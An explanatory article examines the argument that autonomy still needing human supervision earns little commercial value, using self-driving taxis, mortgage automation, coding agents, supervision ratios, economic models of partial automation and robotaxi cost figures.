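# Why autonomy that still needs human supervision is said to capture little commercial value

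## What is the argument, and what counts as supervision?

Autonomy is the ability of a machine to carry out a task without a person operating it. It has become a commercial question because of self-driving cars and AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Companies sell both largely on the human time they save. A driverless taxi has no driver to pay, and a coding agent writes a program while the programmer does something else. Many of these products still have only supervised autonomy, meaning that the system does the task but a human supervisor must watch it, approve its steps or check its results. In unsupervised operation, nobody watches each case, though people may still respond when the system requests help.

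The argument that supervised autonomy captures little commercial value starts from the premise that autonomy is valuable mainly because it frees human time. A system that may fail at any moment needs a person present and ready to act, which takes up that person's time even when nothing goes wrong. So most of the value arrives only when the system is reliable enough for the person to leave. These premises don't always hold, because some buyers want safety or mobility more than time, and some failures can wait an hour for attention.

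### The car and the mortgage

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend), made the argument in a short February 2020 essay, *Value of the Long Tail*. Wentworth imagines a self-driving car that works 99% of the time, so that a human driver has to step in to prevent an accident on one trip in 100. He guessed that it would generate less than 10%, and maybe less than 1%, of the economic value of a car that drives at least as well as a person without help. The first car still needs a human driver, and most of the value comes from removing the driver. Wentworth measures that value in time. Full self-driving would give every worker in the United States about an extra hour each weekday, roughly the average commute there and back. He thinks emergency braking, cruise control and automatic parking are also valuable, but far less so.

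A commuter who made two trips a day in such a car would experience a dangerous failure about once in 100 trips, or once every ten working weeks. The commuter could not know beforehand which trip would fail, so they could not sleep or read on any of them, and the car would free almost none of their attention.

Wentworth presented both percentages as guesses and did not calculate them from wages, fares or sales, so they show the direction of the claim but should not be relied on as estimates.

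The essay's other example comes from Wentworth's time at a mortgage start-up that wanted to automate as much of loan approval as possible. The team correctly expected that software could handle at least 90% of approval conditions (the points a lender has to settle before it lends), weighted by how often they came up. But people still had to work on most of the loans, because most had something unusual about them. One applicant had a government-subsidized loan that required extra paperwork, another had income from alimony or a side job, and another had a roof repair in progress or a former spouse on the title. Engineers call this a long tail, meaning many kinds of unusual case that are each rare but together occur often. Once a person had to handle any part of an application, the company could not offer the instant answer it had hoped to sell.

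Software that can handle 90% of a loan's conditions may still leave most loans needing human work. Suppose a loan has 20 conditions and the software has an independent 10% chance of failing on each. The chance that the loan gets through with no human work is 0.9^20, or about 12%. These numbers are only an illustration, but the same compounding occurs in any process where many steps must all succeed.

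The car is an example of supervised autonomy. Nearly every trip needs no help, but the driver cannot know in advance which one will. The mortgage company, by contrast, had partial automation, in which the machine does part of a task, or some of the cases, and people do the rest. Its staff had work to do on most files, so a better warning system would hardly help the company, while it would help the driver a great deal. Wentworth named conditions for the problem to arise, including that one person cannot usefully oversee many cases at once.

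Wentworth's follow-up essay, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, argues that fixing problems as they come up will never reach the end of the tail. In its example, a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause a failure, which gives 100 to the sixth power, or a trillion, possible failure points. (The number of different sets of six is smaller, about 1.2 billion, but still too large to work through one by one.) In the comments, one reader objected that a large number of possible failures does not make them likely. Another proposed a threshold instead. In that reader's invented figures, a product that fails 0.1% of the time might win 1% of its potential market, one that fails 0.01% of the time half of it, and one that fails 0.001% of the time nearly all.

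The argument's claim about a threshold has held up better than its figure of a trillion. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven more than 200 million miles with no human driver by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). This record shows that engineers can make failures rare enough to remove the driver, at least in the cities Waymo serves. It doesn't show that patching alone is enough, because Waymo credits simulation and purpose-built safety checks as well as repeatedly finding faults and retraining. Nor does it contradict the claim about value, which concerns what a system earns while it still needs supervision.

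The same reasoning applies to AI agents. Researchers often describe an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes with a 50% success rate. *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* points out that people can't necessarily hand over all tasks shorter than an agent's horizon. Tasks where reliability is critical and the result is hard to check are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

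The argument matters to the debate on AI risk because many plans for keeping agents safe rely on human oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines this oversight as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. If Wentworth is right, a firm that keeps its supervisors gives up most of the money it could make, so it has a financial reason to remove them. Firms would have no such reason if supervised systems sold as well as unsupervised ones, and a law requiring oversight would then cost them little.

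### Driver assistance, driverless cars and agents

Driver assistance means features that steer and brake a private car while its driver stays responsible and attentive. In driverless operation, the system does all the driving and the people inside are passengers. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page guide from the US road-safety regulator, describes the difference as "You drive, you monitor" against "system drives, you ride."

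The industry's scale of driving automation, which the standards body SAE International launched in 2014, runs from Level 0 to Level 5. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a group that educates the public about self-driving vehicles, explains the levels by what the human has to do. Up to Level 2, where the car both steers and controls its speed, the person in the driver's seat is driving, even with feet off the pedals, and must supervise constantly. A Level 4 car never requires anyone to take over, but it works only under limited conditions. The handout gives the example of a local driverless taxi. Level 5 removes those limits. Level 3 is a difficult case for the argument because the car drives itself in some situations, such as a traffic jam, but the human must take over when prompted. This gives a commuter some attention back but gives a taxi company nothing, since the driver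 is still in the car.

Product names are a poor guide to these levels. Tesla sells a driver-assistance package called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence* (2026) states in a footnote that the driver must stay attentive and that "The vehicle is not autonomous." According to NHTSA, every vehicle now for sale in the United States needs its driver's full attention at all times.

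No standard scale for agents has the same standing. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) counts a system as a software agent if it plans and acts on its own toward a user's goal, using tools and interacting with its environment, which excludes a program that only completes the line of code a person is typing. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It illustrates them with one agent and one request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI, and changes only the user's role. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms and summarizes what the user finds. When the user is a consultant, the agent draws up the plan and does the research itself, and the user comments along the way.

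The same underlying model can have different levels of autonomy. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, because even a very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action. A developer can therefore keep supervision after it is technically unnecessary, or remove it too early.

### Ways of supervising

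Constant watching takes all of the supervisor's time. Drivers do it when they use driver assistance, and so do safety drivers, who are paid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and can intervene. Safety drivers include the "safety monitor" that some companies put in the passenger seat. Constant watching seems to be rare with agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found that most never followed an agent's reasoning as it worked. The researchers suspect this was because developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. That explanation may not apply to today's longer runs. Also, 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company.

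Under step-by-step approval, as *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes it, the software pauses before an action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. The paper warns that too many approval requests reduce the efficiency gained by delegating and can make the reviewing worse. People also tire of them. Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, show that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. According to *The 2026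 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), approving every action in a long chain is impossible. It recommends human decisions at points chosen by the risk and reversibility of the action.

The developers talked mostly about review, which means checking an agent's output and repairing it. How much they reviewed depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line that went into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Review suits work that can wait to be checked, such as a draft or a piece of code. It can't help when a car is about to hit something, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that it also falls short for agents, because some of their actions are irreversible and some of their errors don't show in the output. The developers also spent time before the agent started, when there was nothing yet to watch, setting limits on it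 and jointly planning the task.

With help on request, the system, rather than a person, decides when a human gets involved. In driverless cars this is called remote assistance, and staff elsewhere advise the vehicle on request without driving it. A report on the practice from Senator Markey's office describes staff who come in when a car cannot proceed or its system is uncertain how to, and who generally do not control its steering, braking or acceleration. Waymo (2025) says that its cars contact a human for extra information in uncommon situations and stay in control throughout, and the title of its later account, *Advice, not control* (2026), makes the same point. Waymo has an obvious interest in that description, but the Senate report's general account agrees with it.

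A car that gets such help still counts as unsupervised, since nobody watches it between calls. One person can therefore look after several vehicles, and the number of vehicles per person is called the supervision ratio. The weakness is that the car has to detect when it needs help, so it won't call if it misreads a scene with full confidence.

### Paid and unpaid supervisors

People who make this argument often confuse two cases that look alike from the street. One is a taxi with a safety driver, where the firm has replaced the driver with another employee, whom it pays to supervise. The passenger gets much the same ride with or without supervision, so the firm bears the whole cost of it, on top of the cost of the self-driving equipment.

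In a private car, the customer supervises without pay. Tesla charges $99 a month for its package, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Subscriptions*, and pays no wages for supervision. The need for supervision affects Tesla only through the price people will pay and the number who subscribe, so a firm can make money on supervised autonomy even when it frees very little time. Wentworth's essay mixes the taxi and private-car cases. Needing a human driver sounds like a taxi company's problem, but the hour a day belongs to commuters in their own cars.

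Coding agents resemble the private car in that the user is also the overseer, a double role that is central to Mitchell and colleagues' paper. The company that sells the agent pays nothing for this oversight. But the user is often an employee, whose employer pays for both the agent and the hours spent checking it. Those hours can be the employer's largest cost.

Tesla has used both unpaid and paid supervision at the same time. Its subscribers watched the road unpaid, and still do, while its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, started in 2025 with paid monitors in the cars. By July 2026 the company was reporting more than 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles, according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). A month later, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin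 fleet appeared to be running fully autonomously.

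## When does a remaining supervisor wipe out the savings?

The savings from a supervised system depend on how long the supervision takes compared with the work it replaces. A safety driver works as many hours as the old taxi driver did, so the company saves no labor. A programmer who spends ten minutes reading code that would have taken two hours to write saves most of that time. Wentworth's argument applies far better to the taxi than to the programmer, and *Value of the Long Tail* gives two conditions that explain the difference.

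### Wentworth's conditions

One condition is that unusual cases are common in total, even if each kind is rare. Where nearly every case is ordinary, a firm can automate the ordinary ones and give the rest to a small staff. The mortgage start-up could not do this, because most of its loans had something odd about them. The other condition is that one person cannot usefully cover several tasks at once. If one person can, the firm still employs people but spreads each person's pay over many cases. Wentworth expects most of the value to lie in the long tail only where both conditions hold. Unusual cases are common in many fields, so the outcome more often depends on whether one person can cover several tasks.

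Wentworth suggests that the need for fast reactions may make it impossible for one person to supervise several cars. A driver has at most a few seconds to prevent a crash, which is too little time for someone whose attention is on another car. The mortgage company faced a similar deadline because it planned to give instant answers.

Supervision can also limit the savings when a person has to understand a whole case to settle any part of it. When a loan is close to the border between approval and refusal, its conditions depend on each other. The lender may need one of three documents unless some other fact holds, and may accept one of the three only in certain circumstances. An employee therefore has to understand the whole file before settling even one condition. Suppose that understanding a file takes 40 minutes and settling its ten conditions takes two minutes each, for a total of an hour.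 Software that settles nine of the ten conditions saves 18 minutes, or 30% of the labor.

Many jobs don't meet these conditions. *Self driving car bets*, an essay that warns against generalizing from cars to other uses of AI, points out that driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance. Most driving is easy, and the important part is avoiding mistakes in the rare dangerous moments. Software engineers can test and think about their code before anyone relies on it, so the essay argues that there is little reason to expect reliability to hold back AI in software engineering as much as it has held back self-driving cars. This argument is convincing for writing code, which does nothing until somebody runs it, but less so for agents that take irreversible actions.

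### Vehicles per supervisor

If each supervisor looks after n vehicles, an hour of driving takes 1/n hours of supervision instead of an hour of a driver's time. This saves 1 − 1/n of the driving labor.

| Vehicles per supervisor (n) | Share of driving labor saved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 100 | 99% |

A company that goes from one vehicle per supervisor to two saves half its driving labor. At ten vehicles per supervisor it has saved 90%, and removing supervisors altogether would save only the remaining 10%. Most of the savings therefore come once one person can supervise several vehicles, well before supervision ends. Wentworth's claim that the value lies in removing the human holds when the supervisor sits inside the car and can look after only that one, but not when someone in a control room can look after a dozen.

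The formula counts only hours of labor. In money, the saving is 1 − w/n − e, where w is a supervisor's hourly pay divided by a driver's, and e is the hourly cost of the self-driving equipment as a fraction of a driver's pay. With invented figures of 1.2 for w and 0.3 for e, a company with one supervisor per vehicle loses half a driver's pay in every hour of driving. It gains 10% of a driver's pay with two vehicles per supervisor, 58% with ten, and 70% with no supervisors at all. A modest ratio of vehicles to supervisors can turn a loss into a profit, but equipment costs limit the saving even with perfect autonomy.

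None of this helps if a person supervising ten vehicles can't prevent accidents in any of them. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, asked whether safety-critical work can be done without one human supervising each machine at all times. They studied self-driving cars merging onto a highway, with remote supervisors who could take control. In their scheme, software calculates whether the merging car and a car already on the highway could both reach the merge point within the next few seconds if they accelerated as hard as possible. A supervisor takes over only if both could. The researchers set the window at 5 to 8 seconds because people in an earlier study needed about that long to take control of a vehicle safely.

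Supervisors in this scheme are free between risky merges, so a group of them can share a fleet. Hickert and colleagues found that the need for supervision fell by orders of magnitude when self-driving cars on the highway made room for merging vehicles. The number of supervisors per vehicle also fell as more of the traffic became self-driving. Their analysis covers one maneuver on single-lane roads, and it depends on positions and speeds showing the danger in advance. There is no such warning when a car mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. Whether a supervisor can cover several vehicles therefore depends less on how fast an emergency unfolds than on whether it can be predicted 5 or 8 seconds ahead.

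Supervisors share a fleet more efficiently in large groups. Suppose each vehicle needs a person 1% of the time, at moments unrelated to the other vehicles' needs. If one supervisor has 20 vehicles, two or more will need help at once about 1.7% of the time, and at least one will have to wait. If ten supervisors share 200 vehicles, the ratio is the same, but more than ten vehicles will need help at once less than 0.001% of the time.

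This calculation fails when many vehicles need help at once for the same reason. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers a United States in which every vehicle drives itself and remote operators help on request. It compares 147,000 simultaneous requests with a national staff of 19,072 operators, or nearly eight requests per operator. A power cut or a flood could have the same effect on a smaller scale. If a company's cars can stop and wait, it will lose some rides on such a day. If they need immediate help to stay safe, the company has to staff for the worst day, so each operator will cover far fewer cars on ordinary days.

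### Checking an agent's work

A supervisor usually checks an agent's work afterwards, so the cost of supervision depends on how long checking takes and how often the work is bad. For example, a task might take a person 60 minutes without an agent. With an agent, the person spends 20 minutes on briefing and checking, and the AI costs the equivalent of 2 minutes' wages. The person also has to redo 5% of the outputs from scratch, which adds an average of 3 minutes per task. The total cost is 25 minutes' wages, so the agent saves 35 minutes' wages per task.

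This is a large saving for a system that a person checks every time. The person spends 23 minutes per task, so one worker can get through about 2.6 times as many tasks, which is like looking after 2.6 vehicles. Checking would have to take 55 minutes to wipe out the saving, and it may well take that long if the work is hard to check. If the agent ran for half an hour and the person had to watch it throughout, the saving would shrink from 35 minutes to 5.

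The firm can save more by checking fewer outputs. The table compares the minutes per task for checking every output and for checking a random one in ten. It counts all 20 minutes as checking time.

| | Check every output | Check one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 20 | 2 |
| AI | 2 | 2 |
| Redoing faulty work | 3 | 0.3 |
| Total cost | 25 | 4.3 |
| Saved out of 60 | 35 | 55.7 |
| Tasks with an unnoticed fault | 0% | 4.5% |

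Dropping nine checks in ten saves another 20.7 minutes per task but leaves an unnoticed fault in 4.5% of tasks. This pays only if an unnoticed fault costs the firm less than about 460 minutes of wages (20.7 ÷ 0.045), or a little under eight hours. That is true of a clumsy paragraph in an internal memo, but a payment to the wrong account may cost far more.

When 5% of outputs are faulty, finding and repairing one fault takes 460 minutes, because a person spends 400 minutes checking 20 outputs on average to find it and then 60 minutes redoing the task. If only 1% are faulty, the total rises to 2,060 minutes, or about 34 hours. A more reliable agent therefore gives the firm a stronger reason to stop checking, unless the remaining faults are very expensive.

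Briefing changes these figures because even unchecked tasks need it. If briefing takes 5 of the 20 minutes, checking one output in ten saves 51.2 minutes instead of 55.7, and the break-even point for time lost to a fault falls from 460 minutes to 360. If briefing takes 10 minutes, the break-even point falls to 260.

The example also assumes that checks catch every fault, but real checks miss some. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. Participants who read a detailed list of the agent's steps, with summaries in between, missed small errors that had large effects. If checks catch only half the faults, 2.5% of tasks still go out faulty even when a person checks every task. The break-even loss from a fault rises from 460 minutes to 860, because each fault found now takes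 twice as much checking. Poor checking therefore reduces safety both by letting faults through and by making the checks look like a waste of money.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this trade-off for a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it unchecked. As above, the cost of delegating is the cost of the AI, plus the cost of checking, plus the cost of redoing work in which the worker finds an error. Putting more effort into checking raises the chance of finding an error, but with diminishing returns. The worker chooses whatever is best for them personally.

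In this model, a slight difference in skill at spotting errors may lead one worker to check carefully and another to delegate without checking. A worker may also have reason to stop checking when the employer would still want the checks. This happens in Huang and colleagues' example, where the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. These numbers are assumptions, so the model shows that the problem can occur among perfectly rational people but not how common it is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly lists checks that cost more than they are worth among the reasons human oversight is unstable.

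Instead of choosing outputs to check at random, a firm can send people only those the AI is unsure about, much as a driverless car contacts remote assistance. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) tested this on difficult financial questions. When the system released only answers that reached a confidence threshold of 0.90, it handled 31.71% of the questions without an expert, and 13.46% of the released answers were wrong. Allowing the AI a second round raised the share it handled to 62.87%, with an error rate of 14.44%, and roughly halved the number of questions left for experts. But about one in seven released answers was wrong even though the system was confident in it, so confidence was a poor substitute for a check on questions this hard.

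### Two models of partial automation

In the examples so far, the AI's quality was fixed, but a firm can also choose how much accuracy to pay for. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) studied this choice for computer vision (software that interprets images) in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation, which seems to directly challenge Wentworth's argument.

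Their model treats the degree of automation as continuous. Let W be what the firm originally paid people for a task, δ the share of the work that depends on vision, r the share of that visual work which the AI takes over, and κ the cost of the AI. The firm's total cost is then

W × [δ(1 − r) + (1 − δ)] + κ.

People still do all the non-visual work and any visual work the AI leaves. A more accurate AI raises r and lowers the wage bill, but it also raises κ. The firm picks the accuracy that minimizes the total cost.

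To find r, Li and colleagues measure how much uncertainty the AI removes. A worker sorting photographs into eight equally common kinds needs three yes-or-no questions to place each one, because each answer halves the possibilities. If the AI narrows the choice to two kinds, one question remains, so Li and colleagues assume that the worker needs a third of the original time. They support this with psychological experiments in which people's reaction times rose in proportion to the uncertainty of a choice.

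To study the cost of accuracy, researchers trained an existing vision model for new tasks under 80 combinations of task difficulty, amount of data and model size. Adding resources improved accuracy by less and less. In a simple task with two possible answers, a small system could replace 80.4% of the visual labor, while a system with four times the data, five times the training steps and 20 times the model size could replace 91.1%. In a task with 500 possible answers, the same increase raised the share from 35.1% to 75.1%. The last few percent are therefore the most expensive to automate, and a firm may do better to leave them to people.

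The researchers then applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations in the United States. To estimate how accurate human workers are, they surveyed 3,778 people in 2023 through Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys. The respondents, whom the researchers describe as domain experts, had at least two years of work experience and said they knew the occupation. An average of ten people per task estimated how often workers make mistakes and how often someone guessing blindly would be wrong. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimated how many separate judgments each task involves and how many possible answers each judgment has, and five researchers reviewed its estimates. The inputs are therefore informed guesses, since nobody measured error rates at work.

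In the model, automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of pay for visual work if every firm has to build its own system. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. The main obstacle is a fixed cost of about $3.5 million per system over five years, which only large employers can recover. That figure comes from an IBM forecasting project and is adjusted for wage inflation. Coding agents now do much of this kind of engineering, so the cost is probably lower today.

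The result is very different when firms share systems. If one supplier can serve everyone in the economy who does the same task, automation is worthwhile for 99.6% of the pay for visual work, and full automation alone accounts for 95.8%. Li and colleagues regard this as an upper limit. But suppliers of driverless taxis and AI agents spread the cost of one system over many customers, so they are closer to this case than to that of a firm building software for its own staff. For them, the model suggests full automation. The paper's conclusion about the long run depends heavily on who pays for development.

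*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) presents a second model, with two essential sub-tasks. Doing more of one can't fully make up for doing less of the other. Within a sub-task, machines can replace people if the technology exists. Growiec calls automation partial when one sub-task still requires people, and full when machines can do both.

A simple version of Growiec's formula shows the difference. Suppose machines do an amount M of one sub-task, people do an amount H of the other, and output is 2MH/(M + H). With M and H both at 1, output is 1. Raising M to 9 increases output to only 1.8, and output stays below 2 however large M gets, because human work has become the bottleneck. People and machines are complements here, meaning that more machines make human work more valuable. People's share of the income rises from 50% to 90% as M goes from 1 to 9, and approaches 100% as M grows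 further.

Once machines can do both sub-tasks and are productive enough, people and machines become substitutes. Output can then grow with the number of machines, and people's share of the income falls towards zero. Growiec illustrates the change with Kodak and Instagram. Kodak automated parts of photography for decades and employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, while a team of 15 founded Instagram in 2010. A second example, Amazon replacing the Borders bookstores, is weaker because people still handled the books in Amazon's warehouses and delivery vans.

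Growiec's result supports Wentworth in one respect, since the economics of a task can change when the last human part disappears. But their reasons differ. In Wentworth's taxi example, the cost of the supervisor cancels the saving. In Growiec's partly automated economy, machines do raise output, up to a limit, but most of the gain goes to the people who do the part that machines can't, which may also disappoint a firm.

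### Adding the cost of watching

Neither model counts the time people spend constantly watching the machines. In the model of Li and colleagues, a person works only on the uncertainty that the AI leaves. If the AI removes 90% of the uncertainty, the person's time on the visual work falls by 90%, and nobody spends time checking the AI's 90%. In Growiec's model, people and machines do separate sub-tasks, and nobody watches the machines. Both models therefore describe partial automation, as at the mortgage company, and leave out supervised autonomy.

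Including the supervisor's time substantially changes the result of Li and colleagues. When firms in the same industry share systems, the partly automated systems in their model do an average of 93.4% of the visual work, which would save about 56 minutes per hour of work. If a person had to spend 20 minutes checking the AI's part, the saving would fall to 36 minutes. If the person had to watch for the full hour, nothing would be saved, however much of the work the AI did. Reaching full automation would then suddenly save the whole hour, provided the watching could stop. The original model has no such jump, because the human work shrinks smoothly to nothing as accuracy improves.

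Growiec's model can represent supervision if the human sub-task is watching the machines. It also needs a limit of n vehicles per supervisor, because Growiec lets additional machines partly make up for scarce human work, while a driverless fleet can't run extra cars without anyone to watch them. The number of vehicles on the road is then the smaller of M and nH, where M is now the number of vehicles and H the number of supervisors. At n = 1, every additional vehicle needs an additional person, as it did before automation, but at n = 10 the same staff can run ten times as many vehicles. The result again depends on the supervision ratio, and a company can again make most of the savings while it still employs supervisors.

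The two models are compatible because Li and colleagues study how much automation is cheapest for a firm when wages and the amount of work are fixed, while Growiec studies what happens to wages and output across an economy as machines become more productive. A firm may be right to leave the last 5% of a task to people because automating it would cost too much, but if every firm does the same, that 5% may still hold back the whole economy. We can't tell from either result whether Wentworth is right about a particular product, because that depends on how long its supervisor has to spend watching.

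A third model, from Ide and Talamàs's *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), is closer to remote assistance. Less knowledgeable workers handle routine problems and pass the exceptions to experts, whose help takes time. AI agents can fill either role. In the model, total output is higher when AI can work autonomously than when it can only advise people, but the least knowledgeable people gain more from AI that only advises.

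In the more productive arrangement, people work only when the AI sends them a problem. Suppose AI workers need help with one problem in 20, and helping takes an expert a tenth of the time that the AI spends on an average problem. One expert could then support 200 AI workers, if the requests were evenly spread. This assumes that the AI flags every problem it can't solve. If it doesn't, somebody also has to check the other 19 problems, and one expert can support far fewer than 200 AI workers.

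## How much does a self-driving taxi or truck save while a person stays on board?

A company that keeps one supervisor in each vehicle saves no driving labor. The savings it gives up depend on the driver's pay as a share of the cost of a ride, which is close to nine-tenths in Zurich and less than half in Jakarta.

### The driver's share of the cost

These shares come from a method for comparing the costs of taxis, private cars and buses. *Cost-based analysis of autonomous mobility services* (Bösch, Becker and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method, and *Impact of vehicle automation and electric propulsion on production costs* (Becker, Becker and colleagues, 2020) applied it to 17 cities in 14 countries. The method starts with what an ordinary car costs to buy, insure, park, fuel and repair. It adjusts each item for automation, an electric motor and the discounts a large fleet can get, then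 accounts for local wages, interest rates and taxes. Finally, it uses average speeds, trip lengths and passenger numbers to convert the total into a cost per passenger-kilometer, which is the cost of carrying one passenger one kilometer.

The researchers assumed that sensors and computers would add $5,000 to the price of a car, that insurance would cost half as much, and that smoother driving would save 10% on fuel and tires. They also assumed that cleaning would cost more, because a driverless taxi has nobody on board to tidy up or discourage a mess. It would need a proper cleaning after every 40 rides, compared with every second day for an ordinary taxi. All the driverless figures are forecasts for a mature service using mass-produced equipment. The table gives the results for six of the cities, in US dollars at 2016 exchange rates.

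| City | Driver's hourly wage | Driver's share of taxi cost | Cost per passenger-km with a driver | Forecast without a driver (electric) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | $35.52 | 87% | $2.76 | $0.41 | −85% |
| Tokyo | $16.97 | 85% | $2.44 | $0.44 | −82% |
| San Francisco | $19.00 | 80% | $0.93 | $0.22 | −77% |
| Austin | $15.00 | 78% | $1.45 | $0.39 | −73% |
| Jakarta | $1.74 | 43% | $0.28 | $0.16 | −41% |
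| Delhi | $0.79 | 46% | $0.09 | $0.06 | −34% |

Almost all of the change in cost comes from automation. In Austin, for example, a driverless taxi with a gasoline engine would cost $0.38 per passenger-kilometer, about the same as an electric one.

Driverless taxis save more in rich cities because wages differ far more between countries than equipment prices do. A taxi driver in Zurich earns about 45 times as much per hour as one in Delhi, but the sensors cost $5,000 in both cities, which is 14% of the modeled price of a car in Zurich and 68% in Delhi. After adjusting for local price levels, Becker and colleagues found that an ordinary taxi costs about 70 cents more per passenger-kilometer for each extra $10,000 of median income. Income explained about half of the variation in ordinary taxi costs between cities, but only about 1% for driverless taxis. They treat these fitted trends as a rough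 guide, since taxi costs vary more among rich cities than among poor ones. They also suggest that in poorer cities the saving may be too small to make up for losing a driver who can help passengers and deal with surprises.

So companies should feel the most pressure to remove the driver where wages are high. In Delhi, where wages are low, a company would lose very little by keeping its drivers, but it would also have little reason to buy self-driving equipment.

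By the Austin figures, a self-driving taxi would save nothing if it still carried a person paid the driver's wage. An ordinary taxi costs $1.45 per passenger-kilometer, of which $1.13 is the driver and $0.32 is everything else. The driverless taxi is forecast to cost $0.39, a saving of $1.06. It has no driver to pay, but its other costs are 7 cents higher, mainly because cleaning rises from about 3 cents to 10. Putting a person back in the car at the same wage brings the total to $1.52, which is 7 cents more than the ordinary taxi. If that person also keeps the car clean, the two cost about the same.

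### How far to trust the forecasts

The equipment price looks like the most optimistic assumption, but the driverless taxi would still be much cheaper than the ordinary one if the equipment cost ten times as much. In the Austin figures, $5,000 of equipment raises depreciation by 1.3 cents per passenger-kilometer, because the model spreads it over 300,000 kilometers of driving. Equipment costing $50,000 would add about 13 cents, bringing the cost of the driverless taxi to about $0.51 per passenger-kilometer, a little over a third of the cost of the ordinary one.

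Two other assumptions are harder to check. The model leaves out the cost of remote staff, assuming that the company will save as much by no longer having drivers to manage. It also assumes that driverless taxis will be as busy as ordinary ones, with passengers on board for 46% of their operating hours.

Fares in 2025 and 2026 don't yet match the forecasts. According to Truslow and Higgins of the Eno Center for Transportation, a Washington research group, a Waymo ride in San Francisco costs slightly more on average than an Uber or Lyft ride, although Waymo's prices have been falling. In Austin, Waymo's fares are similar to Uber's or slightly higher. If driverless rides already cost 70% or 80% less to provide, Waymo is not passing the saving on to riders.

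But low fares in a supervised service don't show whether supervision pays, because a company with plenty of cash can charge almost anything during a trial. Tesla's service in San Francisco is notably cheaper than Waymo, Uber or Lyft, even though its cars still have a person behind the wheel. Tesla has to pay for both a driver and self-driving equipment, so by the arithmetic above its service should be the most expensive of the four to run. Truslow and Higgins think Tesla may be subsidizing the rides while it finds out whether the service is viable.

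### A safety driver by the mile

If a safety driver earns $25 an hour and the car averages 15 miles an hour, the company pays $1.67 in wages for every mile, the same as it would for an ordinary taxi driver on that hourly pay. The company also pays for miles without a passenger. If passengers are on board for 60% of the miles, wages come to $2.78 for each mile that earns a fare.

If the sensors and computers cost $50,000 and last for 300,000 kilometers (about 186,000 miles), they add 27 cents a mile. With a safety driver on board, the company therefore spends $1.94 a mile on the driver and equipment, compared with the $1.67 an ordinary taxi firm spends on a driver. Once the safety driver is gone, the company saves $1.40 a mile relative to the ordinary firm. Better software changes neither the 27-cent loss nor the $1.40 saving, because a safety driver who intervenes once a month costs the same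 per mile as one who intervenes every ten minutes.

The wage cost per mile depends as much on average speed as on pay. It is 83 cents at 30 miles an hour and 42 cents at 60. A person on board therefore costs the most per mile in slow city traffic, where taxi companies find most of their customers.

### Tesla's service in Austin

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin went from fully supervised to largely unsupervised in little more than a year. It opened in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Y cars, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, and a safety monitor rode in every one. The electric-car news site ArenaEV reported that monitors were on board for all of the first 250,000 miles.

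Tesla expected this phase to be short. On its October 2025 earnings call, it said it would remove safety drivers from large parts of Austin by the end of the year (TeslaMagz, *Tesla Q3, 2025 earnings call*). Elon Musk, its chief executive, announced the first rides without a monitor in January 2026. In March, however, Electrek (2026) found that only one such car was operating at a time, in a small part of the service area. For a time, Tesla also moved its monitors from the robotaxis into chase cars that followed them, according to Electrek's September article *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. Chase cars are useful for testing, but they make each ride more expensive because the company has to pay for a second car as well as the monitor.

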